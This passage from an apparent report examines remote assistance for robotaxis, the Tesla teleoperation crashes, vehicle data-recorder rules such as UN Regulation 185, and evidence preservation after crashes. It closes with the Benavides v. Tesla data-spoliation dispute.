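A remote assistant usually deals with a vehicle that has stopped, or is about to stop, because its software can't determine how to proceed. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind something grey in its lane. The assistant needs the raw video to see that the object is an empty bag, and the perception outputs to tell whether the bag is why the car stopped. With only the outputs, she would see a box labelled "obstacle" and have no means of correcting it. She should also see the planned path, so that she knows which way the car will go if she tells it to ignore the bag.

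The assistant has more time than the driver on the unlit road. If she takes twenty seconds to answer, a video delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference, and the main consequence is a blocked lane. But her answer may be out of date by the time the car acts on it. If a child has run up to the bag in the meantime, "go now" is no longer a safe instruction, though "the object is a bag" is still true. An assistant should therefore supply facts or suggest a route, and the vehicle should check its surroundings again before it moves.

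Waymo described roughly this arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Waymo wrote that its remote staff don't steer or control the vehicle but offer guidance that the driving software can accept or reject. Other services typically work this way too, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

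The software can reject an assistant's advice, but this protects against her mistakes only if its own perception is sound. It requests help when it is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer on that point. The assistant's screen can make a wrong answer more likely. A label that looks certain can sway her judgement of a blurred image, and a view stitched together from several cameras can look complete even when mud covers one of the lenses. Marking the areas that no sensor currently covers would help.

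### The remote driver

A remote driver needs much more information than a remote assistant because she has to judge gaps and kerbs from video, without feeling the slope of the ground or a wheel's first contact with an obstacle. Boxes around detected objects and a projected path may help her judge distances, but they are as delayed as the video.

Suppose the delays from the camera to the remote driver's screen and from her pedal to the vehicle's brakes total 0.3 seconds. In that time, the vehicle travels 1.2 metres at 9 mph (about 14 km/h) and 4.2 metres at 50 km/h. In Molly's case there was about one second to spare. A remote driver who took that second to react would begin to brake 4.2 metres too late and hit Molly at about 25 km/h.

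The delay also varies with the mobile connection, and an image that is a second old looks the same as a fresh one. A remote driving station should therefore show how old the image is, and the vehicle should stop by itself if the delay grows too long.

Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis. A few months before May 2026, it told US lawmakers that these staff may do so below 10 mph (O'Kane, 2026, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*). Two of the 17 crashes Tesla reported from its Austin service between July 2025 and March 2026 happened during remote driving. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) includes the crash narratives, which Tesla had at first redacted.

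In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and its automated driving system did not get it moving again, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took over, gradually sped up and turned left towards the other side of the street. The car mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took control of the stationary car, drove straight ahead and struck a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front-left wing and tyre. O'Kane adds that each car had the safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

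Delay alone doesn't explain these crashes very well. At such speeds a car travels little more than a metre in 0.3 seconds, and neither the fence nor the barricade was moving. The operators may have had a poor view of the car's front corners or misjudged the distance, but the narratives that Alvarez reproduces don't include what was on their screens or how old the video was. Without those facts nobody outside Tesla can tell whether to blame the operator, the display or the connection. Each car also had a monitor sitting inside, with a direct view of the road, who failed to prevent the crash. Perhaps each monitor assumed that the operator could see the obstacle.

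A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026. Electrek reports that a Tesla operator was remotely steering a robotaxi out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. No one was injured. The low speed limited the damage but didn't help the operator see the stump. It is hard to judge from three crashes how risky remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff do it.

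In its letter to Markey, Waymo denied using remote driving, with one narrow exception. A specially trained employee can prompt a stuck vehicle to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said nobody had used this function outside training. At 2 mph the vehicle moves about 27 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, so delay is hardly a concern, but the employee still has to know that the space ahead is empty.

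### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the AI Act seem directly relevant to these screens. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A display that made drivers more trusting without helping them to intervene would be hard to defend under this article. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use.

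Articles 12 and 14 do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which are models that an authority must certify before the manufacturer can sell them. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few other provisions cover high-risk AI in products governed by the EU's vehicle type-approval and general safety regulations. Articles 107 and 109 amend those two regulations so that when the European Commission writes further rules under them for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logging and oversight.

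"Take into account" leaves the Commission plenty of discretion and puts no duty on a carmaker until new vehicle regulations impose one. A driver whose dashboard showed an empty road where a man was standing therefore can't rely on Article 14 against the manufacturer, and an investigator can't use Article 12 to insist that the car should have logged what it perceived.

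## Deciding what the vehicle must record

An investigator can read only the data the vehicle stored, so someone has to decide in advance which data it will store and what will trigger it to keep them. A robotaxi company may record far more than any law requires, but outsiders can count only on the legal minimum.

The rules describe two kinds of recorder, the event data recorder (EDR) and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A DSSAD logs when the automation was in control and, under newer rules, what the automation did and sensed around an event. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of advice to the British government, compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD logs the time of each takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, severe failure and detected collision. When triggered by an event such as a collision, it also keeps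 a time series of measurements repeated over several seconds.

Chen and Hynd worked with collision investigators to separate the data an inquiry needs from data that would only be helpful, then tested the list on invented incidents. The table applies a similar test to the crash on the unlit road. It assumes that each rule covered the vehicle and that something triggered the recorder.

| Rule | Vehicles | What the vehicle keeps, and when | Could settle | Would leave open |
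|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 49 CFR Part 563 | Light vehicles whose maker fits an EDR | Speed, accelerator and brake use for 5 seconds before a crash (20 under a 2024 amendment), if an airbag fires or speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds | How fast the car was going and when the brakes came on | Whether the automation was on and what it detected |
| UN Regulation 160 | Cars and vans | Similar data, with an extra trigger if a pedestrian-protection device, such as a pop-up bonnet, fires | The same, plus the status of some assistance features in later versions | What the software detected |
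| UN Regulation 157 | Vehicles with automated lane keeping (Level 3) | A timed log of activations, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, failures and detected collisions | Whether the system or the driver was in control | What the system detected |
| Germany, road traffic act, section 63a | Vehicles with highly or fully automated functions | Position and time at each change of control, takeover request or malfunction | Who was in control, where and when | Speed, braking and perception |
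| Germany, section 1g | Vehicles with autonomous functions | Speed, acceleration, software version, outside commands and more, in accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves, malfunctions and interventions by remote supervisors | Whether an outside command or a fault played a part | What the software detected, since the section lists neither objects nor images |
| China, GB 44497-2024 | Vehicles with an ADS | Timed events, and a time series around a collision | Whether the system was in control and how it behaved | Why the software acted as it did |
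| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | A timed log that includes emergency manoeuvres, collisions and exchanges with a remote operator | Whether a person elsewhere intervened | What the software detected, if only the log survives |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Vehicles with an ADS | Timed events, and a time series with vehicle motion, detected objects and images around a triggering event | Whether the man was visible and whether the software had listed him | Why the software missed him, and who should have prevented it |

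The car on the unlit road had driver assistance, so only the top two rows could apply to it. This is awkward because blame for a crash is hardest to divide when a driver and a machine shared the work. The UN group that drafts the recorder rules is trying to narrow the gap. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, reports that the group has been discussing data from driver assistance and from drowsiness and distraction warnings, and that the next revision of the EDR rules is due in March 2027.

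### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common vehicle rules, voted for two parallel texts on automated driving systems. Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 is meant to work under other regulatory systems too, including that of the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

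Neither text yet obliges a carmaker to fit a recorder. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules should enter into force in roughly a month, but Regulation 185 will take much longer. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, it will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The companion regulation depends on each country's own process. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that a country may decide it can't incorporate the text and send the forum a written explanation. China's delegate told a UN working party that her country's corresponding rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

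The recording requirements are in an annex to each text and developed from a guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The vehicle must log the time when somebody switches the automated feature on or off, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer state. It must also keep a time series of data from around a triggering event, including its own motion and information from its sensors.

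Recording images became mandatory late in the drafting. The draft sent to the World Forum in March 2026 had a row for "visual images" but didn't say whether they were compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the April correction, which made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party on automated vehicles adopted a revision in May that put the word "Mandatory" into the table. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the final June version incorporated the working party's changes, including those to the data recording specifications.

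So images are almost certainly compulsory under the adopted text. The evidence for the exact window is slightly less direct. The April corrections to both texts give the 7 seconds, as does a May amendment to the global regulation. The summary of the May revision to Regulation 185 mentions only the new word and the removal of brackets, which suggests the drafters had already settled the window.

### A list of objects, pictures, or both

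Regulators argued over detected objects for more than a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists papers on the subject from Germany and the European Commission in March 2025, a joint paper from the two in May, and a British proposal in December on data retention and visual representation. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) records a joint proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of the data from the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in February 2026. The drafting group approved recording parameters and definitions of detected objects that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

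The definition of "detected" matters because perception software handles many possible objects that it has not confirmed. Suppose it gives the man in the dark coat a 30 per cent chance of being a pedestrian for two frames, drops him, and picks him up again a second later. If "detected" means that the software had confirmed an object, the record will not show him until the last second. An investigator would conclude that the software never registered him, when it had registered him and discarded the evidence, which is a different fault and needs a different repair. A rule could also limit the list to objects near the planned path, which would leave out the man just before he stepped off the pavement.

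An end-to-end network, the kind of system covered in a paper the Commission put forward in March 2025, may have no list of objects to record. A manufacturer could add an output that lists objects only for the recorder, but that list might have little to do with how the car drove, as happened with the cyclist and Motional's test car. Camera images avoid this problem because they don't depend on how engineers built the software.

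Camera images alone may not show why a vehicle failed to respond to a pedestrian. On an unlit road, the camera may have recorded an almost black image while the lidar recorded a dozen points from the pedestrian's coat. If the vehicle kept only the images and an object list that omitted him, an investigator might blame the darkness, even though the lidar had detected him and the software had ignored the detection. The full sensor data would reveal the software's error, but manufacturers are more reluctant to store that data than any other kind.

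### How much there is to store

The estimates of raw sensor data cited earlier, 1.4 to 19 terabytes an hour, date from 2020 or before. A rough calculation for newer cameras gives a figure in the same range. An 8-megapixel camera recording 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second produces 360 megabytes a second, so eight of them would produce about 10 terabytes an hour, not counting lidar or radar.

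Fourteen seconds of data at the older rates take up between 5.4 and 74 gigabytes. An object list for the same period takes up about 0.9 megabytes if it records a hundred objects ten times a second. This assumes 64 bytes per object, which is enough for its class, position, size, speed, heading and confidence score, and gives a rate of 64,000 bytes a second.

| Record of 14 seconds | Approximate size |
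|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 5.4 to 74 gigabytes |
| Compressed video, eight cameras at 20 megabits a second each | 280 megabytes |
| 100 objects with six predicted paths each | 21 megabytes |
| 100 objects without predictions | 0.9 megabytes |

The row with predictions assumes 30 points on each path. Including predictions makes the file more than twenty times larger, but it would still fit on any phone. Without them, nobody could tell whether the planner was using a prediction that the man would wait at the kerb.

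CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European association of automotive suppliers, asks for proportionate recording duties. It makes the industry's main complaint, warning that excessive retention would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks. The objection is fair for keeping every frame from every sensor but weak for keeping object lists. At 230 megabytes an hour, a private car driven 300 hours a year would fill about 69 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so it could record its object list continuously without a trigger.

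Litigation, as well as cost, gives manufacturers a reason to record less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports the global regulation but worries about how the data could be used in court. It argues that recorder data, safety files and incident reports would together form an extensive body of evidence, and that American litigants have unusually broad rights to demand such evidence. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has little reason to record more than the law requires. That is a reason for someone other than the manufacturer to set the minimum, even if the concern about litigation is legitimate.

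### What sets the recorder off

In the unlit-road crash, an ordinary EDR might have saved no data. If the car weighs 1,600 kilograms and the man 80, hitting him at 35 km/h slows the car by about 1.7 km/h. Hard braking slows it by another 3.2 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total of about 4.9 km/h, well below the 8 km/h change that triggers the recorder. The airbags would probably not deploy either, so the EDR would save data only if the car had a pop-up bonnet or similar device and it fired. Chen and Hynd also warn that EDRs may not record collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

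A DSSAD is supposed to cover such cases, because any collision the vehicle detects triggers it, whatever the change in speed. But the vehicle may not detect every collision. If a robotaxi rolls over somebody's foot at walking pace, its motion sensors may register no more than they would for a pothole, and its perception software may have lost track of the person when she dropped below the cameras' view.

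Lorries and buses make the problem worse. A 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary car at 50 km/h loses less than 2 km/h. Recorders for heavy vehicles therefore use other triggers, such as a sudden deceleration or the last time the vehicle stopped. CLEPA and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, argued in May 2026 that these are unreliable signs of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) reports their view that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for records the vehicle must keep for months. That objection is reasonable, because city buses often brake hard in normal service. CLEPA and OICA would accept airbag deployment or a new independent trigger, alongside a detected collision.

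Near misses are harder still, because nothing touches the vehicle. The United Kingdom submitted a paper on them in January 2025. The Commission responded with a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h would reach a man standing 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. If the trigger were set at 1.5 seconds, the car would start a permanent record when it was 21 metres from him and still heading towards him at that speed.

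The difficulty is deciding which objects should trigger the recorder. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h are closing at 100 km/h. When they are 20 metres apart, a formula that uses only straight-line distance predicts a collision in 0.7 seconds, even though each car is safely in its own lane. With this formula, a car on a busy road would trigger its recorder every few seconds. A formula that uses predicted paths avoids most of these false alarms, but it makes the trigger depend on predictions from the software under investigation.

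The negotiations moved quickly in late 2025. At the end of September, the Commission and fka, a German automotive research company, presented an analysis of "Euclidean" (presumably straight-line) time to collision. CLEPA and OICA filed a joint position paper on 31 October, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the Commission's proposal to define and apply the trigger under 5 November. SAE commented on the thresholds. The Commission produced two more papers in December, one of which covered both Euclidean and predicted versions of the measure. By March 2026 near misses had been left to a second phase of work, and the group wanted to clarify the concept and what recording them would add to safety.

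In proposals for the revised EDR rules, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to July 2026, the industry bodies themselves suggest recording time to collision from 0 to 5 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, when automatic emergency braking operates. The dispute is about whether a calculated risk alone should start a recording when the car has neither hit anything nor braked in an emergency.

German law has gone further, at least on paper. Section 1g requires autonomous vehicles to store data in near-accidents but sets no threshold, so engineers still have to choose one. No formula can catch the worst case, in which the software never detects a person who then jumps clear. Without a detected object, the software can't calculate a time to collision, and emergency braking that relies on the same perception won't activate either. The recorder then overwrites the seconds of data that would have shown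 the failure.

### How many seconds, and how often

How many seconds of images the vehicle should keep depends on the question. The man on the unlit road stepped out less than 3 seconds before the collision, so 7 seconds of images would cover his whole path and a little of what came before. They would not cover the alert that the driver may have received 12 seconds before the crash, or the start of a slow takeover, given the times of up to 26 seconds cited earlier. For an automated driving system, the timed log fills part of this gap because it shows when the system asked the driver to take over, but it does not show what the road looked like at that moment.

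Warnings take up so little space that there is no reason to keep them only for the same few seconds as the images. CLEPA and OICA themselves propose that the EDR record drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the 240 seconds before it. These records would show whether the driver on the unlit road had ignored an earlier alert or had heard only the last-second alarm.

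The seconds after the impact also matter because they can show whether the car stopped, whether it detected that it had hit a person, and whether it moved off again. Seven seconds may not be long enough to capture the car moving again if it pauses before pulling over, unless that movement triggers a new recording.

The sampling rate involves a similar trade-off. An EDR that measures twice a second leaves almost 7 metres between measurements at 50 km/h. The brake lights on the unlit road came on 8 metres from the man, so an investigator could misplace the start of braking by nearly the whole remaining distance. At ten measurements a second, the gap is 1.4 metres. In March 2026 the UN group chose the higher rate for the next EDR rules because regulators wanted it for reconstructing accidents, although industry objected to the burden. The June notes show governments and industry still disagreeing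 about sampling rates, so the choice may still change.

Even ten samples a second can miss a brief error. If a network running at 30 frames a second loses a pedestrian for two frames, the recorder may sample just before and just after the gap. The vehicle could avoid this by logging every label change or lost track as a separate event. Each entry would take only a few bytes.

### Where the data sit, and how they disappear

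The trigger comes at the end of the events worth recording, so the vehicle must always hold the latest 7 seconds of data, overwriting anything older. It can do this in volatile memory, which is fast and doesn't wear out but loses its contents when the power fails. Permanent memory keeps its contents without power but wears out with constant rewriting. A collision can cut the power just when the vehicle needs to copy the data from volatile to permanent memory. At a copying speed of one gigabyte a second, 14 seconds of raw sensor data would take between 5 and 74 seconds to copy, while an object list would take about a thousandth of a second.

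As a compromise, a proposed change to the rules for heavy vehicles would let the recorder keep data from one sensitive trigger in volatile memory and write them to permanent memory only if another trigger followed or the driver switched off the vehicle. This would reduce writes to permanent memory in buses that stop constantly. But if the vehicle abruptly lost power before another trigger fired, the data would be lost.

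Fire can destroy permanent memory as well, which matters for cars with large batteries. The UN group discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 and left the question open. A copy sent elsewhere would survive, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes provisions that allow storage on or off the vehicle. But an upload needs a working connection after the crash, and if the vehicle's copy is destroyed, the only one left may be on the data holder's server.

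Overwriting probably destroys more recordings than fire does. A recorder with limited space replaces its oldest entries first. If a bus can store five events and sudden braking triggers two recordings a day, the recording of a Monday morning collision will be gone by Wednesday evening unless the recorder locks it. Germany's section 63a sets the retention period at six months normally, and three years after an accident. A sound rule would lock every recording that involves a detected collision, however slight, and let the others expire.

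### Clocks, versions and seals

Files from different recorders are useful together only if their times match. The version of UN Regulation 160 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the date, time and location of an event. An event data recorder can therefore show that the brakes came on 0.6 seconds before the impact without showing when the impact happened. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes an amendment for vehicles with an automated driving system that keeps this exclusion, which helps protect privacy.

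UN Regulation 157 works around this by requiring the DSSAD to log when the EDR was triggered, so investigators can align the two files. But the DSSAD's times are accurate only to about a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, more than the distance over which the car on the unlit road braked. If an alert appears in one file and a brake command in another, a one-second error could reverse their order, so that a driver who responded to a warning appears to have reacted before it. The simplest remedy is to timestamp every entry from a single clock inside the vehicle and record that clock's offset from satellite time.

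A missing software version can hinder an investigation as much as a missing image. Suppose the manufacturer updates the car two days after the crash, and an engineer then replays the recording on the new version. It detects the man and brakes in time. Without a record of the old version, she can't tell whether the update fixed a fault or the car had worked properly all along. UN Regulation 157 requires the software version to be identifiable for each logged event, and Germany's section 1g also lists it. The record should also include the map version and sensor calibration. A camera that points two degrees off, for example, misplaces a pedestrian 20 metres away by about 70 centimetres to one side.

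Protection against tampering usually starts with a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. Altering even one number in the object list produces a different hash. The vehicle can then sign the hash with a secret key, so that anyone can check whether the file was later changed. This guards against an owner who wants to delete evidence of speeding. It is weaker against a manufacturer that controls the keys, because the manufacturer could alter the file and sign it again. If the vehicle sent the hash to an independent body within seconds of the crash, a later substitution would be detectable. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the people in the images.

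## Preserving and obtaining the data after a crash

After a serious crash, there may be two copies of the recording, one in the car and one on the manufacturer's server. The car can overwrite its copy as soon as someone turns it on again, and the manufacturer can delete the other during routine data cleanup. An injured person usually controls neither copy and may not know they exist.

### What to do, and in what order

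An owner and her insurer can usually decide what happens to the wreck, while a victim has to persuade somebody else to keep it. Otherwise, they all follow much the same steps.

1. Send a preservation demand within days. The letter should go to everyone who might hold part of the record, such as the manufacturer, the car's owner, the salvage yard and the police. It should identify the vehicle and the time of the crash, and ask them to keep the car's computers, the server copy, the upload logs and the software version. This can stop the yard from crushing the car. It also prevents the manufacturer from claiming later that it deleted the file before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

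2. Cut the car off from the network and leave its computers switched off. A wreck that regains power may connect by itself and install an update. Removing its SIM card or working in a shielded room prevents that, but the computer still writes to its own memory as it starts up. Nobody should power it on until a specialist has copied that memory.

3. Make a forensic copy, which duplicates every bit, including the space the computer treats as empty. When a computer deletes a file, it often removes only the reference to it, as if a library had thrown away the catalogue card and left the book on the shelf. The contents survive until something else takes their place. Ordinary copying misses them. The specialist should calculate a hash of the original and of the copy to prove that they match, then work only on the copy, so that a mistake doesn't destroy the evidence.

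4. Ask the manufacturer for its server copy and the upload logs. The request should list every identifier the manufacturer might have filed the data under, including the serial numbers of the car's computers. The logs show whether a file arrived, so the search doesn't end just because an employee looked in the wrong place.

5. Obtain the means to decode the files. That means a description of the format, a glossary of signal names and either the manufacturer's viewing software or somebody who can run it. Otherwise, the manufacturer can hand over everything and leave the recipient with gigabytes of unlabelled numbers.

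6. Document custody from the first day. A written log should show who held each part, when they passed it on and whether anyone powered it up. Without one, nobody can tell whether a gap in the data came from the crash, a police garage or an expert's laptop.

A specialist's fee for obtaining the data could easily exceed the value of a claim for a broken wrist, so in minor cases the injured person will probably depend on an insurer or the police to obtain it.

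### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, most of these steps came years late. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV whose occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

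According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, the car packed its data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and uploaded it immediately. Tesla's headquarters automatically confirmed receipt, and moments later the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do after an upload. No preservation letter could have arrived in time to prevent this. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team later testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy as well.

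About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the computers that ran the car's centre screen and Autopilot to a Tesla service centre, for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician plugged the screen's computer into another Tesla, copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data were corrupted.

The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering on the computer starts automatic processes, possibly including software updates, in the memory that held the snapshot. The police had therefore put the car's copy at risk, and they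 did not obtain it.

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. According to Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs began asking in May 2023 for the crash data and an augmented video, camera footage annotated to show what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. Tesla found the front camera's video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It had searched its servers for the Autopilot computer's identification number and the trip number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

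In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any further logs and augmented video it had. The two sides couldn't agree on what he had said, so no written order followed. In May Tesla repeated that it had nothing more.

That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs were consulting a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would have given the same advice if he had wanted to destroy evidence.

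After long negotiations, Tesla agreed to terms on which he could examine the data himself. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The engineer's testimony about deletion could still be true if somebody had removed the index entries and left the files in storage. Bloom's order doesn't establish whether that happened.

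The hacker used the data to make an augmented video. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, while planning a path straight through the SUV. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it proved that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending.

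The plaintiffs also wanted radar data from the car's logs, which they said would show that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop. If the car had started braking when the video first shows a vehicle, it would still have hit the SUV at about 44 km/h. If it could have relied on the radar at 107 metres, it could have waited about 1.5 seconds before braking and still stopped in time. An investigator with only one of these records could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the car could have stopped.

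### Mishandling or concealment

Smith called Tesla's handling of the data "clumsy" and the result of a perfect storm, and said the company would never have hidden evidence that helped its case. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had talked the police investigator out of requesting the snapshot, tried to delete the server copy and later tried to overwrite the one in the car. They asked Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat the defect in Autopilot as proven.

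She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy them. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs and fees for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video. Her finding deserves more weight than either side's account to the press because she had reviewed the depositions. But she described the burden of proving bad faith as exceptionally high, so her finding doesn't rule out that somebody at Tesla acted deliberately.

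Bloom also reasoned that the plaintiffs' case had suffered little harm, because they had all the data three months before the trial. The plaintiffs therefore weakened the case for punishing Tesla by recovering the data themselves. A family without such a specialist would have suffered far more harm, but could not have proved that the snapshot existed.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million and valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the parents and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Punitive damages of $200 million brought the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

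The missing snapshot may have cost Tesla much more than the plaintiffs' expenses. Tesla (2025) complained in its motion against the verdict that Bloom had ruled Tesla's handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". The motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' own experts, Mary Cummings, who told the press she thought the jury understood the punitive damages to be due to a cover-up. An expert's guess about the jurors' thinking is weak evidence, and the jury had also heard about Elon Musk's promises and other Autopilot crashes. Still, a manufacturer has reason to worry about how a jury will react to a careless search of its servers.

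Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

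### US discovery and lost evidence

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, is the broadest of the legal routes. It can cover perception outputs, software documents and internal emails as well as camera footage. But a victim normally has to sue first, and then depends on her opponent to search its own servers competently. In the Key Largo case, 17 months passed between the plaintiffs' first request and the recovery of the snapshot.

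Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, with penalties as severe as losing the case without a trial. Tesla argued that the magistrate judge's instruction in March 2024 was not an order because nobody had written it down. Plaintiffs should therefore insist on a written order that names the snapshot, the logs and the format, rather than one that asks only for a video, which the manufacturer may never have made.

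Rule 37(e) applies when electronic data that a party should have kept for litigation are lost because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nothing can replace them. A judge can then order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost data were unfavourable to that party, or enter a default judgment, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Bloom did not apply this rule, which would have been a poor fit anyway, since the plaintiffs had recovered the snapshot. In other cases, a dated preservation letter makes it much harder for a manufacturer to deny that it should have kept the data.

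Courts sometimes impose the heavier penalties. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a dispute between two self-driving companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide had left automatic deletion running on its email server and lost the whole company's older emails. The judge entered default against it and two other defendants.

In a separate Florida case, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla did not produce the test reports at issue until July 2025, when it delivered them among 123,000 pages of documents. That case concerned test records rather than a crash recording, but it makes Tesla's explanation that the Key Largo incident was a one-off mishap somewhat less reassuring.

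Future plaintiffs may have to rely more on discovery. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its controls on crash data, and that he could not extract the data if the same accident happened today. If he is right, a victim could preserve the car's computer and still need Tesla's help to read it.

### The Driver Privacy Act

The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research.

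Congress wrote the Act to protect drivers' privacy, and it does little for victims. In the Key Largo crash, it gave rights over the recorder's data to McGee, not to the people he hit. The Act also covers very little of what a modern car records. The federal definition of an event data recorder excludes audio and video, and the Act gives nobody a right to the copy on a manufacturer's server.

A separate federal regulation, Part 563, specifies what these recorders must store and requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available. A crash investigator can therefore buy the equipment to find out when the brakes came on. No such requirement covers a file like Tesla's snapshot, so the plaintiffs ended up hiring a hacker.

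### The EU Data Act

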